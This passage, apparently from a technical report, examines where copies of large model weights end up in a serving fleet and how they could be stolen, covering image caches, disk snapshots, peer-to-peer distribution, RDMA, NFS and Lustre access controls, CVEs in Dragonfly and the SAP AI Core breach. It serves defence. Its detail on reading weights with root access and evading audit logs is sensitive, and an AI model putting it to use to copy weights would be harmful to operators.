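Once a credential has pulled an image to a host, the kubelet keeps accepting it for the cached copy, even if the registry later revokes it. According to Kubernetes, if pods pull with service accounts, an administrator can get around this by deleting and recreating the account, which gives it a new internal ID that no longer matches the kubelet's record. Otherwise, the operator has to remove the image from the host or set the image pull policy to "Always".

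### Drives that come with the image on them

A host in the example fleet needs at least 80 seconds to download the one-terabyte layer. Unpacking it at 500 MB per second would take the runtime about another 33 minutes. By default, the kubelet pulls images one at a time, so other pods on the host may have to wait for the model.

Operators can avoid the wait by preparing a drive in advance. They pull the container image on one machine and save a copy of its drive as a disk image or a volume snapshot. Each new host then starts with a drive made from that copy.

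The registry's access rules do not apply to the snapshot. The cloud provider's disk service manages it under a separate set of permissions for copying snapshots to other regions, sharing them with other accounts and creating drives from them. Someone without access to the registry may still be able to create a drive from the snapshot and read the model. The registry would not log this, because it does not involve pulling the image.

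A snapshot also copies everything else on the drive. If the machine that made it still had an older model in its image cache, every new host receives both models. The snapshot also includes the compressed layers, unless the runtime discarded them. Operators often keep several old snapshots in each region for rollbacks. If the example fleet kept the last five releases in each of four regions, it would have 20 snapshots.

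By default, Kubernetes exempts preloaded images from its credential check, so any pod that runs on the new host can use the model. The documentation describes preloading as an alternative to authenticating to a private registry. An operator that preloads a private model should choose the AlwaysVerify setting, or exempt only the preloaded images that every pod may use. It should also limit who can create drives from the disk snapshot that holds the image, and can encrypt the snapshot with a key that only the serving hosts may use.

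The drives that an operator creates from a snapshot can also remain after their hosts are gone. In Kubernetes, a pod requests storage through a persistent volume claim, and these claims tend to outlive the workloads that created them, according to Kubernetes. Since version 1.37, Kubernetes records by default when a claim was last in use, which helps operators find forgotten volumes, but operators still decide whether to delete them.

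### Keeping the weights out of the image

Operators can instead build an image that contains only the engine and deliver the weights separately. In the simplest version, each host downloads the weights from an object store as ordinary files. The machine that builds the image never receives the weights. The host also needs only one copy of them on its drive, since there is no compressed layer to unpack.

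Kubernetes' image clean-up doesn't cover files that a program downloads, so the operator has to arrange to delete them. If several pods on a host each download the same model to their own storage, the host ends up with several copies.

Image volumes keep the weights in a registry but separate from the engine. Kubernetes (2024) introduced them to mount the contents of an OCI artifact as a directory in a container. An operator can then update the engine without building a new weight layer. Kubernetes' *Use an Image Volume With a Pod* lists the feature as stable and on by default since version 1.36.

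The host still pulls and unpacks the artifact like any other image, so it can hold both a compressed and an unpacked copy. The machine that packages the weights may keep a copy too. The foundation that oversees Kubernetes warns that image volumes require tighter rules on which registries and images a pod may mount (CNCF, 2025).

KServe, open-source software for serving models on Kubernetes, has an older method called Modelcars. The operator puts the weights in a separate image, which runs as a second container beside the engine and gives the engine access to the files. In early versions, the engine could start before the weights were ready. According to KServe's announcement, as reposted by API Evangelist, version 0.14 fixed this by fetching the model image before the main containers start, and KServe then declared the feature stable.

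Red Hat's *Storing models* says this method can reduce disk use because hosts download fewer copies of the same model. That is true when several pods on a host use the model, but each host in the example fleet runs only one replica, so Modelcars could take up 2 TB where a plain download takes 1 TB. KServe also tells users to build the model image from a build file, which leaves the same copies on the runner and in the builder cache as any other build.

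With lazy loading, the host starts a container before the whole image arrives and fetches parts of files as the program reads them. This works well for programs that use only a small part of their image. An inference engine that runs a complete replica must read all the weights before it can answer, so lazy loading shortens the wait less, and most of the model still reaches the host. The host also needs registry access for longer, because it keeps fetching data after the container starts.

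| Method | Copies it removes | Copies that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate files in an object store | Build runner, builder cache, image layers in the registry and mirrors, compressed layer on the host | Master and regional stores, at least one set of files on the host |
| Image volume | Copies from the engine's build, new weight layers after engine updates | Packaging machine, registry, mirrors, both copies on the host |
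| Modelcar | As for an image volume, plus separate downloads by pods on one host | As for an image volume |
| Lazy loading | Usually the complete compressed layer on the host, and any files the engine never reads | Build runner, builder cache, registry, mirrors, the parts read on the host |

For a model as large as the example fleet's, keeping the weights in separate files leaves the fewest copies. Image volumes suit an operator that wants the registry's digests and access rules to cover its models as well as its programs. The operator can reduce the copies on each host by having the runtime discard compressed layers and by setting a maximum image age.

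## Copying weights from host to host

A release takes about 5.6 hours if every host in the example fleet downloads it from the master store, although each host's link could deliver a copy in 80 seconds. Operators avoid most of this delay by letting each host that receives the weights send them to other hosts.

Copying between hosts also means that up to 1,000 more machines hand out the weights, and they don't necessarily check each caller's credential. Otherwise, the fleet's hosts could get the model only from the master store or the four regional stores, which do make that check.

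### How a peer-to-peer transfer works

In a peer-to-peer system, each participating host is a peer. A seed is a peer that fetches the weights from a registry or object store, and a scheduler tells the other peers where to find them. Dragonfly, an open-source system first built for Alibaba's container images, works this way. Dragonfly (2023) lists the main steps for a model server, and Madduri (2026), in *P2P-Accelerated AI Model Downloads*, explains what the seed does. Together they give this sequence:

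1. The model server asks the Dragonfly client on its host for a model.
2. The client registers the download with the scheduler.
3. If no peer has the model yet, a seed starts to download it from the store, in pieces.
4. The scheduler sends the client a list of candidate parents, which are peers it can download from.
5. The client fetches pieces from these parents and checks them.
6. The client can pass on each piece as soon as it arrives, without waiting for the rest of the model.

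Dragonfly's scheduler favours peers with fast connections to the host. According to Dragonfly (2025), peers measure the delay between one another, and the system predicts bandwidth from earlier downloads. Version 2.4.0 added a second round of scheduling on each host, based on current load (CNCF, *Dragonfly v2.4.0 is released!*, 2026).

Splitting the model into pieces makes copying much faster, because a host can pass on one piece while it receives the next. Suppose the master store sends one copy to a seed in each region, and every host can send as fast as it receives. If hosts passed on only complete models, the number of hosts with a copy could at best double every 80 seconds. A 100 MB piece takes 8 milliseconds to send, so even if the 250 hosts in a region formed a single chain, the last would finish only about two seconds after the first.

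| How the release spreads | Sent by the master store | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|
| Every host downloads from the master store | 1,000 TB | 5.6 hours |
| Hosts pass on complete models | 4 TB | 12 minutes |
| Hosts pass on pieces as they arrive | 4 TB | 82 seconds |

Real transfers take longer because links are busy and some hosts are slow. But even at half speed, the fleet would have the new version in under three minutes.

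Madduri gives a similar example, in which 200 hosts need a 130 GB model. If each host downloaded it separately, the source would send 26 TB. With Dragonfly, it would send about 130 GB, or 99.5% less. These figures are calculated, not measured, and assume that no host has to go back to the source.

Copying weights between hosts makes theft harder to spot in the registry's log, which would show four downloads of each release instead of 1,000. An operator that totals the bytes sent to each identity to find unusual downloads therefore also needs records from the hosts that send copies.

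### How hosts check the pieces

A registry's digest normally covers a whole blob, so a host can't check the blob against it until the last byte has arrived. Checking can also take longer than the transfer. One processor core with hardware support calculates SHA-256, the usual digest, at roughly 2 GB per second, so a single 1 TB file would take more than eight minutes.

If each piece has its own hash, the host can check pieces in parallel on many cores and reject a bad one immediately. But the host has to get the list of hashes from a source it trusts, as with a registry's manifest.

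### Five systems

Dragonfly can distribute ordinary files as well as container images, so it suits operators that keep weights in an object store. Version 2.5.0, released in June 2026, can download whole model repositories from Hugging Face and from ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site, according to CNCF's *Dragonfly v2.5.0 is released!* (2026). The client gets the large files through the peer-to-peer network and the rest through Git, the version control system that both sites use. CNCF says the protocol for transfers between peers introduced in version 2.4.0 downloads large files in half the time the previous one took.

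Spegel shares only container images and other OCI artifacts. The hosts keep a shared directory of which host has which content, without a central scheduler. Laine, the project's creator, explains in the talk *Spegel* that every host advertises the digests of all the content in its image store. When a host needs a layer, containerd asks the local copy of Spegel, which forwards the request to a peer that has advertised the digest. If Spegel finds no such peer, containerd goes to the registry.

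Spegel serves layers from containerd's existing store, so it needs no extra copy, but hosts can't save space by discarding the compressed layers.

Two packaged versions of Kubernetes, RKE2 and K3s, include Spegel but leave it off by default. CoreWeave, a GPU cloud company, gives customers installation instructions in *Deploy Spegel mirror*. According to its project page, Spegel comes with no guaranteed support, and its developers focus on home labs and individual contributors. A company that uses Spegel for its most valuable model should plan to review and maintain the software itself.

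Kraken, which Uber built to distribute its container images, uses dedicated seeds called origins and a tracker that connects peers. Uber reports that at peak load Kraken distributed 20,000 blobs of 100 MB to 1 GB in under 30 seconds. Many weight files are larger than that, and Uber normally limits blobs to 20 GB. Under that limit, an operator would have to split a very large model across many image layers.

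Copying weights directly between accelerators, as NVIDIA's ModelExpress does, skips the drives on both hosts. Doing this and also copying the compiled code cut DeepSeek-V4-Pro's startup time to under two minutes.

Moonshot AI's checkpoint-engine replaces the weights in replicas that are already running. Developers need this during reinforcement learning because training keeps changing the model and the inference servers must run each new version. Moonshot AI reports updating a trillion-parameter model across thousands of GPUs in about 20 seconds. A replica that joins later can fetch the weights from the ordinary memory of existing hosts, so those hosts keep a readable copy there as well as in their accelerators.

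These speeds don't show which system is fastest, because NVIDIA timed a replica's whole startup, Moonshot AI timed only updates to replicas already running, and Uber counted many separate files.

### Who can ask a peer for weights

A registry checks the first host's credential before it sends the weights. When a second host requests a copy from the first, the first host usually has no list of who may read the model. It could check with the registry, require a signed permission from the second host, or serve any machine in the cluster.

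The last option can make a model's digest work like a password. A digest is too long to guess, but operators don't treat it as a secret. It appears in manifests, deployment settings and logs, and Spegel's hosts announce their digests to each other. If a peer serves anyone who knows the digest, most people who can inspect the cluster can find the digest they need to request the weights.

In RKE2 and K3s, a host only has to belong to the cluster to download images from its peers. Hosts can share images from a private registry without giving that registry any credentials, so a host may receive an image that the registry would have refused to send it. RKE2's *Embedded Registry Mirror* warns that the system "assumes an equal level of privilege and trust between all cluster members", and K3s' *Embedded Registry Mirror* has the same warning. Both systems keep outsiders away by requiring a certificate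 signed by the cluster's authority to download from a peer, and also a shared key to join the directory.

Suppose the operator of the example fleet adds ten test hosts to the cluster. These hosts run another model, and their registry credentials don't cover the main one. If Spegel is sharing the main model's image, a thief who takes over a test host could still download that image from any serving host in the cluster, because separate credentials for each model protect the registry but not the copies that hosts have already pulled.

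Kubernetes' credential check for cached images controls which pods can use an image already on their own host, but not which other hosts can copy it. Spegel could also weaken the check. When a pod's credentials don't match the kubelet's record, the kubelet's new pull may go to a peer that doesn't check credentials, and it may succeed even though the registry would have rejected it. An operator that relies on both Spegel and the check should test this case.

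Dragonfly's documentation also doesn't describe a step in which one peer checks whether another may read a particular model. Dragonfly's *Security* describes mutual TLS between a client and the scheduler or manager (the service that administers the system), in which both sides prove their identity with a certificate. Madduri explains that the client sends a user's token to Hugging Face or ModelScope for private models, but this protects only the site's copy, not the pieces that peers already hold. Unless a test shows otherwise, an operator should assume that any host able to join the Dragonfly network can get everything the network distributes.

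Uber lists uploader authentication and TLS among Kraken's security features. These help keep false images out, but authenticating uploaders doesn't limit which hosts can download images.

ModelExpress and checkpoint-engine copy weights between the memories of machines that work together on the same model. A new host needs the network address and memory location of the weights, so the service that provides these details effectively controls who can read them. The host doesn't need permission to read the original file in the registry.

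### The 2023 audit of Dragonfly

Peer-to-peer software also has to protect the other files on each host. In July 2023, two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits spent two weeks reviewing Dragonfly. Płatek and Alws (2023), in *DragonFly2 Security Assessment*, reported 19 problems and rated five of them as high severity. Three of the five matter most for model weights, and each later received its own CVE number:

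| Flaw | What a malicious peer could do | CVE |
|---|---|---|
| Peers accepted requests to read and write files anywhere on their host | Read weights and other secrets, change files and possibly run its own code | CVE-2025-59352 |
| The manager issued certificates without checking who owned the address | Impersonate another host | CVE-2025-59353 |
| File checks relied on MD5, an outdated hash function | Swap a file for another prepared to have the same hash | CVE-2025-59354 |

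Only the first flaw directly let a peer read another peer's files. The client could open any file its permissions on the host allowed, including models the operator had never distributed through Dragonfly. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59352* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, states that peers could steal each other's secret data. The entry rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 under version 3 of the standard severity scale but 6.9 under version 4. The higher score is a better guide for an operator with weights on the affected hosts.

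The certificate flaw made mutual TLS useless because a peer could get a valid certificate for any address. The cause was a missing check, which the developers had already marked in the code as work to be done. *CVE-2025-59353 Detail* (2025), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. These ratings fit a flaw that allows impersonation but doesn't itself expose files. The flaw could still help a thief steal a model if the system relied on certificates to decide who could read it.

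The MD5 flaw allowed tampering. Dragonfly calculated an MD5 hash for each piece and then a SHA-256 hash of the list of MD5 hashes, so swapping in a piece with the same MD5 hash left the SHA-256 hash unchanged. An attacker can create two different pieces with the same MD5 hash, but can't feasibly make a false piece that matches someone else's existing one. The attacker would therefore need to influence the contents of the original file, which is much harder with a company's own weights than with a model from a public site. A host would detect the swap if it also calculated SHA-256 over the file itself and compared the result with a digest from a trusted source.

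Płatek and Alws also found that peers sent each other some data over unencrypted HTTP. Someone with access to the network could have read or altered that data without joining the peer-to-peer system.

By 18 August 2023, when Trail of Bits reviewed the fixes, the developers had resolved 11 of the 19 problems and partly resolved five. A peer could no longer overwrite an existing file through the request the auditors had used, but it could still read files and create new ones. The certificate and MD5 flaws remained. In the certificate code, the developers had removed the comments about the missing check without adding the check.

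The public record doesn't make clear when the developers fixed these flaws. The CVE entries, published in September 2025, list version 2.1.0 as the fix for all three, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-59353* (2025) lists every earlier version as affected by the certificate flaw. But Dragonfly (2023) announced version 2.1.0 on 7 August 2023, eleven days before the review found the flaws still unfixed, so running 2.1.0 doesn't prove that an operator has the fixes.

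Dragonfly (2025) announced a client written in Rust with version 2.2.0, so the 2023 audit doesn't cover the client that operators install now. In the setup described in the current security documentation, a separate program called cert-manager issues the certificates, and hosts load them from a Kubernetes secret. This avoids the request that caused CVE-2025-59353. But if all hosts load the same certificate, it proves only that a host belongs to the system, not which host it is.

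Operators still have to set some protections themselves. The documentation includes the manager console's default key for signing login tokens, with an instruction to change it. HTTPS and password protection for the client's proxy are optional.

### Reading memory across the network

RDMA (remote direct memory access) lets a network card read another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system. ModelExpress and checkpoint-engine can use it to copy weights, and Dragonfly's *Roadmap v2.6* lists it as a planned feature.

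The host offering the weights registers the memory holding them with its network card, which returns an access key. The host then sends the memory address and key to the other host, directly or through a coordinating service. The other host's network card uses the address and key to read the weights.

TLS normally runs in software, which RDMA bypasses to save time. Weights copied this way therefore cross the network in plaintext unless the operator encrypts them in hardware. Some network cards can do this, but the operator has to choose those cards and turn the feature on. Many operators instead put the accelerators on a separate network, which protects the weights only as long as every machine on it is trustworthy.

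The access check is also much simpler than a registry's. The network card checks that the request comes over an established connection and has the right key for that region of memory, but not which user, pod or model is involved. The key is only 32 bits long and travels in plaintext on an unencrypted network, so it protects better against programming errors than against an attacker. The operator has to control who can connect to the coordinating service and to the RDMA network. Flaws in the software that sets up these connections can undermine both controls, as happened with vLLM's integration with Mooncake, a library for such transfers.

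Normally, only a few programs on a host can reach the copy of the weights in its accelerators' memory. RDMA makes that copy readable from other hosts for as long as the memory stays registered. A remote read doesn't open a file or pass through the operating system, so the host's file access logs don't record it. An operator has to look for it in the coordinating service's records and in the traffic counters of network cards and switches.

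A theft inside the data centre could be very fast. Servers with eight accelerators often have one 400 gigabit per second link per accelerator, or 3,200 gigabits per second in total. At that speed, copying a terabyte takes 2.5 seconds, so an alert would probably come too late to stop it.

RDMA also complicates the digest check. An inference engine may rearrange weights when it loads them and split them among accelerators, so the copy in memory no longer matches the digest of the original file. The receiving host needs a new digest for the rearranged weights, or it has to trust the sender.

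### Controls and their cost

Operators usually start with mutual authentication, in which each host has its own certificate and checks the other's before any transfer. This requires an authority that issues certificates only to hosts that can prove their identity, a requirement Dragonfly failed to meet in 2023. The operator also has to renew certificates before they expire. Encrypting a 100 gigabit per second transfer occupies a few processor cores on each side. Authentication and encryption keep outsiders from reading the weights, but without further controls, every host with a valid certificate can access every model.

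Tokens for individual artifacts can limit each host to its own models. The registry or another trusted service checks a host's permissions and signs a short-lived token containing the host's name and the model's digest. A peer verifies the signature without contacting the registry and compares the name in the token with the host's certificate, so a token stolen from one host doesn't work on another. The example fleet would need 1,000 tokens per release, and issuing them is very little work compared with sending 1,000 TB. The operator also gets a central record of which hosts asked for the model. The main drawback is that the peer-to-peer software has to support these tokens, and an operator may need to develop that support itself.

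Operators can achieve some of this with existing software by dividing hosts into separate peer groups. In RKE2 and K3s, hosts exchange images from a registry only if the operator turns on sharing for that registry on each host. An operator can give an unreleased model its own registry and enable sharing only on the hosts that serve the model. The operator should avoid RKE2's wildcard setting, which turns on sharing for all registries.

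A smaller group has fewer hosts to copy from, but even ten hosts that share one download cut traffic from the store by 90%. Keeping the groups up to date is harder. When a host switches to another model, the operator has to remove it from the old group and delete its old weights. RKE2 can hinder the deletion because it stops Kubernetes' automatic clean-up from removing images loaded from archive files, so that they stay available to other hosts.

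The operator can also encrypt the weights before distribution, so that peers exchange only encrypted pieces. A machine that gets all the pieces then can't read the model without the key, which a separate service can withhold. All hosts have to receive the same encrypted file, because if the operator encrypted it differently for each host, the pieces wouldn't match and hosts couldn't share them.

Encryption adds a decryption step to every start. At 4 GB per second per core, a host would need about 250 seconds to decrypt 1 TB on one core, or about 16 seconds on 16 cores. To keep serving other peers, the host also has to store the encrypted file alongside any decrypted copy. This method doesn't work for direct transfers between accelerators, because the weights there are already in plaintext. An operator that uses those transfers for their speed has to rely on authentication and a closed network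 instead.

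## Shared filesystems mounted across a cluster

An operator can keep weights on a filesystem shared by all the hosts in a region instead of copying them to each host's drive. Each host mounts the filesystem as an ordinary directory, and the inference engine opens the weight files there. If the example fleet replaced its regional stores with four shared filesystems and kept nothing on host drives, the maximum number of copies would fall from 3,005 to 2,005. But a single mount can give each host a path to every model on the filesystem, including models it never serves.

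NFS is the long-established standard for sharing files between Unix machines. It usually has one server that sends files to many clients, the hosts that mount it. Amazon's EFS is a cloud version. Lustre is a parallel filesystem, which splits large files across many storage servers so that a client can read from several at once. Google and Amazon offer managed versions of Lustre. WEKA is a commercial parallel filesystem.

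### How the server checks a request

NFS has several ways to identify users. One of the oldest and simplest is AUTH_SYS. When a program opens a weight file, the check goes as follows:

1. The client's operating system looks up the numeric ID of the user running the program, for example 2001, and the IDs of the user's groups.
2. The client sends these numbers to the server with the request.
3. The server compares the numbers with the file's owner and permissions.
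4. If user 2001 may read the file, the server sends the data.

The server has no proof that the request came from user 2001. No authority signs or verifies the numbers, according to *Towards Remote Procedure Call Encryption by Default*, a document from the IETF, which sets internet standards. The request also names the client machine, but the client can enter any name and servers typically ignore it.

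Noveck (2026) argues in *Security for the NFSv4 Protocols*, a draft revision of the NFS standard, that earlier versions obscured these problems by presenting AUTH_SYS as merely optional, and that operators kept using it heavily. The draft would probably advise clients against using AUTH_SYS without further protection, but would stop short of a ban, which would put existing software in breach of the standard.

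Lustre also relies on its clients by default. According to its operations manual, connections use the "null" setting, which provides no security, unless the administrator chooses another. This default works if the operator controls every client and nobody untrustworthy can gain root (administrator) access on any of them.

### What root squash leaves open

A thief who gains root on one client can send requests to the server as root. AWS's *Lustre root squash* explains that on a server without further protection, root bypasses the permission checks and can read, change or delete any file.

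Root squash removes this privilege by having the server replace ID 0 with the ID of an account that has few rights, often "nobody". But a thief with root on a client can run programs as any other user, and the server then receives that user's ID. If user 2001 owns the weights, the thief can read them as user 2001. Lustre's manual warns that root squash doesn't prevent access to files that belong to other users.

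Root squash maps a client's root user to the account "nobody", which can still read any file that everyone has permission to read. Many teams set such permissions on model directories so that colleagues can use the models. Root squash then stops a thief from altering the weights but not from copying them.

Google Cloud's *IP-based access control* describes root squash on its managed Lustre as "best effort" and not meant as a security guarantee. Root squash is off by default, and customers can't turn it on from the web console. Google tells customers to rely mainly on firewall rules that let only trusted machines connect. It also recommends disabling IP forwarding, a setting that could let a machine fake its IP address and escape root squash.

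Root squash can also break legitimate work. Thomas (2025), an administrator writing on a Lustre mailing list, suspected that it was making batch jobs fail. The program that started the jobs ran as root, and after the server changed its ID to "nobody", it could no longer enter the users' private directories. AWS lets customers exempt chosen clients from root squash, which solves such problems but leaves root on those clients as powerful as it was without root squash.

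### Limiting what each client can see

An NFS server has a list of exports, the directories it offers and the client addresses that may mount them. An operator can export each model only to the hosts that serve it. By default, a Linux NFS server checks that a requested file is on the exported filesystem, but not that it is inside the exported directory. Putting each model on its own filesystem is therefore safer than exporting separate directories of a single one.

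Lustre's equivalent is the nodemap, a group of clients with shared access rules. Lustre assigns each connecting client to a group by network address. The administrator can restrict a group to one directory, which its clients then see as the whole filesystem.

A nodemap can also translate user IDs. The Lustre Collective's *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (2026) gives an example in which each tenant (a customer or team with its own area) has 100,000 IDs. The server adds 100,000 to every ID from the first tenant and 200,000 to those from the second. Root on the first tenant's client becomes user 100,000, and no ID that the client is allowed to send maps to one of the second tenant's users. The client can still claim to be a different user, but only one of its own tenant's users.

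Lustre puts clients that match no group in a default nodemap. It normally maps their users to "nobody", which can still read any file open to everyone, so the Lustre Collective's example stops these clients from mounting the filesystem.

Since Lustre 2.16, administrators can also choose which administrative powers each group has (Vef, 2025, *Lustre Nodemap Update*). One of these powers is access to Lustre's log of file activity, which a thief could use to learn what the operator records.

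All of this depends on the client's network address being genuine. *Changing nodemap membership paradigms* (Buisson, 2025) describes two ways to ensure that. Either users don't have root on the clients, so they can't change the network settings, or the clients have to authenticate with a key. The first fails once a thief has root, but the operator can still separate the groups at the network switches so that a host on the research network can't use a serving host's address.

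### Kerberos and TLS

With Kerberos, users and programs prove their identity to a central server and receive tickets, which the file server can verify. Someone with root access to a client can use any ticket or key on that host, but can't impersonate a user who has never left one there.

An inference engine has to start without anyone typing a password, so the operator stores its Kerberos key in a file on the host. A thief with root can use that key to read everything the engine's account can read. Kerberos therefore helps most if each model has its own account. Lustre also gives each client a credential for root, so the operator still needs root squash. According to the Lustre manual, administrators can save effort by installing the same root credential on many clients, but one compromised client then makes all of them insecure.

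Lustre's lightest Kerberos setting authenticates clients and adds a checksum to the data, with little overhead. Its strictest setting also encrypts the data but reduces performance the most, according to the manual. An operator that needs full speed may choose the lightest setting, which leaves the weights readable on the network.

TLS can protect NFS traffic, including user IDs, from anyone listening on the network. If the server and client also verify each other's certificates, an unknown machine can't connect. The IETF recommends this mutual check for AUTH_SYS. But someone with root access on a known client can still send another user's ID, because TLS authenticates the machine, not the user. The client also has to refuse unencrypted connections, because an attacker on the network can make it appear that the server doesn't support TLS.

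Lustre can instead use a shared secret key for each nodemap, or group of clients. In 2025, Buisson presented an unfinished newer version in which the key alone determines the client's group, so an operator can move a client by changing its key. Any client with the key can join, so a stolen key may work from another machine, though the administrator can ban individual addresses. In 2026, the Lustre Collective still listed weak tenant authentication among Lustre's problems.

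| Control | What it stops | What root on a client can still read |
|---|---|---|
| Root squash | Reading files as root | Files of any other user, and files open to everyone |
| Exports or nodemaps by address | Reading outside the directories assigned to the client | The directories assigned to it, and others if it can forge an address |
| Mutual TLS | Connections from unknown machines, and eavesdropping | Files of any user whose ID the server accepts from that client |
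| Kerberos with root squash | Posing as users who have no credentials on the client | Files of users and programs with credentials there, and files open to everyone |

### SAP AI Core, 2024

SAP AI Core is a service on which SAP's customers train and run their own models. In 2024, Wiz found that any machine with network access to the service's shared filesystems could read them. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how its researchers used an ordinary customer's basic permissions to run their own code in a pod, as the service allows.

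A network proxy in the pod blocked most internal connections. SAP's rules prevented customers from running as root, but let them choose almost any other user ID, including the proxy's. The network restrictions exempted the proxy's own traffic, so the researchers could use its ID to reach the internal network.

There Wiz found six Amazon EFS filesystems that required no credentials. Wiz says this is a common problem because EFS's default configuration lets anyone who can reach a filesystem over the network view and edit its files. The six held large amounts of customers' code and training data in folders labelled by customer ID. Wiz doesn't mention model weights, but any weights on the same filesystems would have been just as exposed.

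The researchers also found other internal services that required no authentication and used one to take control of the whole cluster. With that access, an attacker could have read other customers' models directly.

Wiz reported the flaws on 25 January 2024. SAP released a first fix on 16 February and replaced the affected secrets, but Wiz got around the fix twelve days later using two new flaws. SAP had fixed everything by 15 May. Wiz says its research compromised no customer data, though it doesn't explain how SAP secured the six filesystems. Wiz concludes that SAP had treated its internal network as trusted, and that authentication on the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident.

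### Research, evaluation and serving together

Developers often use the same filesystem for research and serving so that every host can read a newly trained model immediately. Suppose one region of the example fleet has a filesystem that holds 20 models of 1 TB each. It is mounted on 250 serving hosts and on 125 other hosts that researchers use for training, evaluation and logging in.

If the filesystem trusts its clients, root on any of the 375 hosts can read all 20 models, which makes 7,500 host-model combinations. Each of the 250 serving hosts needs only one model, so 250 × 19 = 4,750 of these combinations are unnecessary, even if every research host needs all 20.

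Adding research hosts also gives a thief more ways to reach the weights. Researchers log in to these hosts and install packages from the internet, and evaluation hosts may run code that a model has written. Even if the operator has locked down its serving hosts thoroughly, a thief can get the same weights from a less protected research host.

When containers share a host, the host often mounts the whole filesystem and Kubernetes gives each container access to one directory. The Lustre Collective points out that the separation between users then depends entirely on Kubernetes and the containers. Someone who breaks out of a container can reach everything the host has mounted. In Lustre's usual setup, a host also belongs to only one nodemap (a group of clients that share the same access rules), so a host that runs both research jobs and a model server needs access to the files of both.

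The operator can avoid much of this with a separate filesystem for serving. A transfer job copies each approved model there, which adds one copy per region. Research hosts can't mount this filesystem, and serving hosts can no longer read unreleased models.

### Snapshots, backups and replicas

A filesystem snapshot preserves all files as they were at a particular moment. Lustre's snapshots use copy-on-write, so the snapshot and the live filesystem share the same data until someone changes or deletes a file. Deleting a model removes its name from the live filesystem, but the data remains until the administrator deletes every snapshot that contains it.

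Lustre's manual suggests mounting snapshots on login hosts so that users can recover lost files themselves. Those users may then be able to read models that the company has withdrawn. A snapshot also preserves the old permissions, so if an administrator restricts access to a model that everyone could read, everyone can still read it in earlier snapshots.

Suppose the operator takes a snapshot every week and keeps each one for 12 weeks. Every two weeks, it releases a new model version and deletes the old one. Each deleted version remains in snapshots for another 11 to 12 weeks, so the filesystem holds five or six deleted versions at any time.

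An operator may back up the filesystem to an object store and mirror it in another region. Each copy has its own administrators, credentials and deletion schedule. Weights deleted from the filesystem may disappear from the mirror within minutes but remain in the mirror's snapshots, and a backup may keep them for years. Weights are easier to replace than most data because the master copy exists elsewhere, so an operator can leave the serving filesystem out of snapshots and backups and restore it from the master copy if it fails.

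### Telling theft from a model load

When a replica starts, its engine reads every weight file from beginning to end, as does a thief who copies the model. In the example fleet, 25 new hosts in each region load the model every day, so one stolen copy would raise that region's daily traffic by 4%. On a release day, when all 250 hosts load a new version, the increase would be 0.4%. A thief who reads 10 MB per second needs about 28 hours to copy a terabyte and causes no noticeable peak in traffic.

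Many filesystems record too little to help detect theft. Lustre can log file activity, but by default it doesn't record when a file is opened or when an attempt to open one fails. Buisson (2017) lists the changes that made it possible to record both, including a limit on how many open and close records Lustre writes. Logging every access on a busy filesystem takes up space and can slow it down.

WEKA's log is also off by default, according to *Audit and forwarding management*. Once the operator turns it on, a record can include the client's address, the user ID, the file's path and whether the program asked to read or write. It doesn't include the number of bytes, so a program that reads only a file's header looks the same as one that copies the whole file. The category called "read" covers only directory listings, so an operator has to select "open" to see who opened a weight file.

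An operator can estimate the number of bytes transferred from network counters, and Lustre can also total the traffic for each nodemap. These totals don't identify the model, so the operator has to combine them with the records of opened files.

The log records the user ID that the client sent, so a thief running programs under the engine's account is logged as the engine. The client's address is better evidence if the network prevents clients from forging it. IBM's *Introduction to file audit logging* says that the company's Spectrum Scale filesystem also records access by root directly on a host.

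The most useful check compares the log with the scheduler's records of which replicas started where. The operator can then look for:

- a serving host that opens a model it doesn't serve
- a host that reads its own model again although no replica has started
- a login or research host that opens every file of a production model
- any host that opens weights in a snapshot, which WEKA's records identify
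- repeated failed attempts to open different models.

These checks work best on serving hosts, whose behaviour is predictable. Researchers legitimately open many models, which is another reason to give them a separate filesystem. But a thief on a serving host may not need to read from the filesystem, because the model is already in the host's memory.

### Separate volumes and object storage

Some cloud providers let an operator create a storage volume for each model and attach it read-only to many hosts. The provider's permissions control who can attach a volume, and they don't depend on a user ID from the host. If a host's credentials don't allow it to attach other volumes, a thief with root on that host can read only the models whose volumes it has attached.

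A separate filesystem for each model has a similar effect. The Lustre Collective says that giving each tenant its own filesystem isolates data strongly but requires much more infrastructure and ties each tenant's speed to the size of its filesystem.

This last point matters for model weights, which take up little space relative to the number of hosts that read them. Suppose a provider supplies 1 GB per second for each terabyte. A shared filesystem of 20 TB then delivers 20 GB per second, while one that holds a single 1 TB model delivers only 1 GB per second:

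| | One 20 TB filesystem | One 1 TB filesystem per model |
|---|---|---|
| Models that a host can reach | 20 | 1 |
| Time to send one copy | 50 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Time to send 250 copies | 3.5 hours | 2.9 days |
| Space needed for 20 GB/s on every model | 20 TB | 400 TB |

An operator can speed up the smaller filesystems by buying the extra space. It can also read one copy of the weights from each filesystem and have hosts pass it on to one another, which cuts a release from nearly three days to about 17 minutes. The hosts then also need the access controls for peer-to-peer transfers.

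If an object store has separate permissions for each model, someone with root access on a host can open only the models that the host's credential covers. Object stores can serve many hosts at once, but each request takes longer to start than on a fast parallel filesystem, which makes small reads especially slow. Many operators download the files to a local drive first, which leaves the hosts holding the local copies that a shared filesystem avoids.

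For the example fleet, which serves one model, a shared filesystem is a reasonable choice if it holds only that model and only serving hosts can mount it. A thief on a serving host can then read only the files that the host already needs. A company that serves many models, or can't keep researchers off the serving filesystem, gets better protection from separate volumes or an object store, but has to accept slower loading or pay for more capacity.

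## Local drive caches and what deletion leaves behind

Weights on a host's local NVMe drive often remain after the replica that used them is gone. How long they remain depends on the program that wrote them and, after deletion, also on how the drive handles erased data.

### What writes weights to the drive

An inference engine often fetches a model with Hugging Face's download library, which saves the files in a cache directory. The library names each large file after its hash and adds links with the original filenames. When the developer publishes a new version, the library downloads it and keeps the old version until someone deletes it.

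How long the cache lasts depends on where the operator puts this directory. If it is inside the container, it is deleted with the container. To let later pods reuse the files, the operator can mount longer-lasting storage at the same path, as NVIDIA's *Model Caching* shows in an example for its Dynamo serving software.

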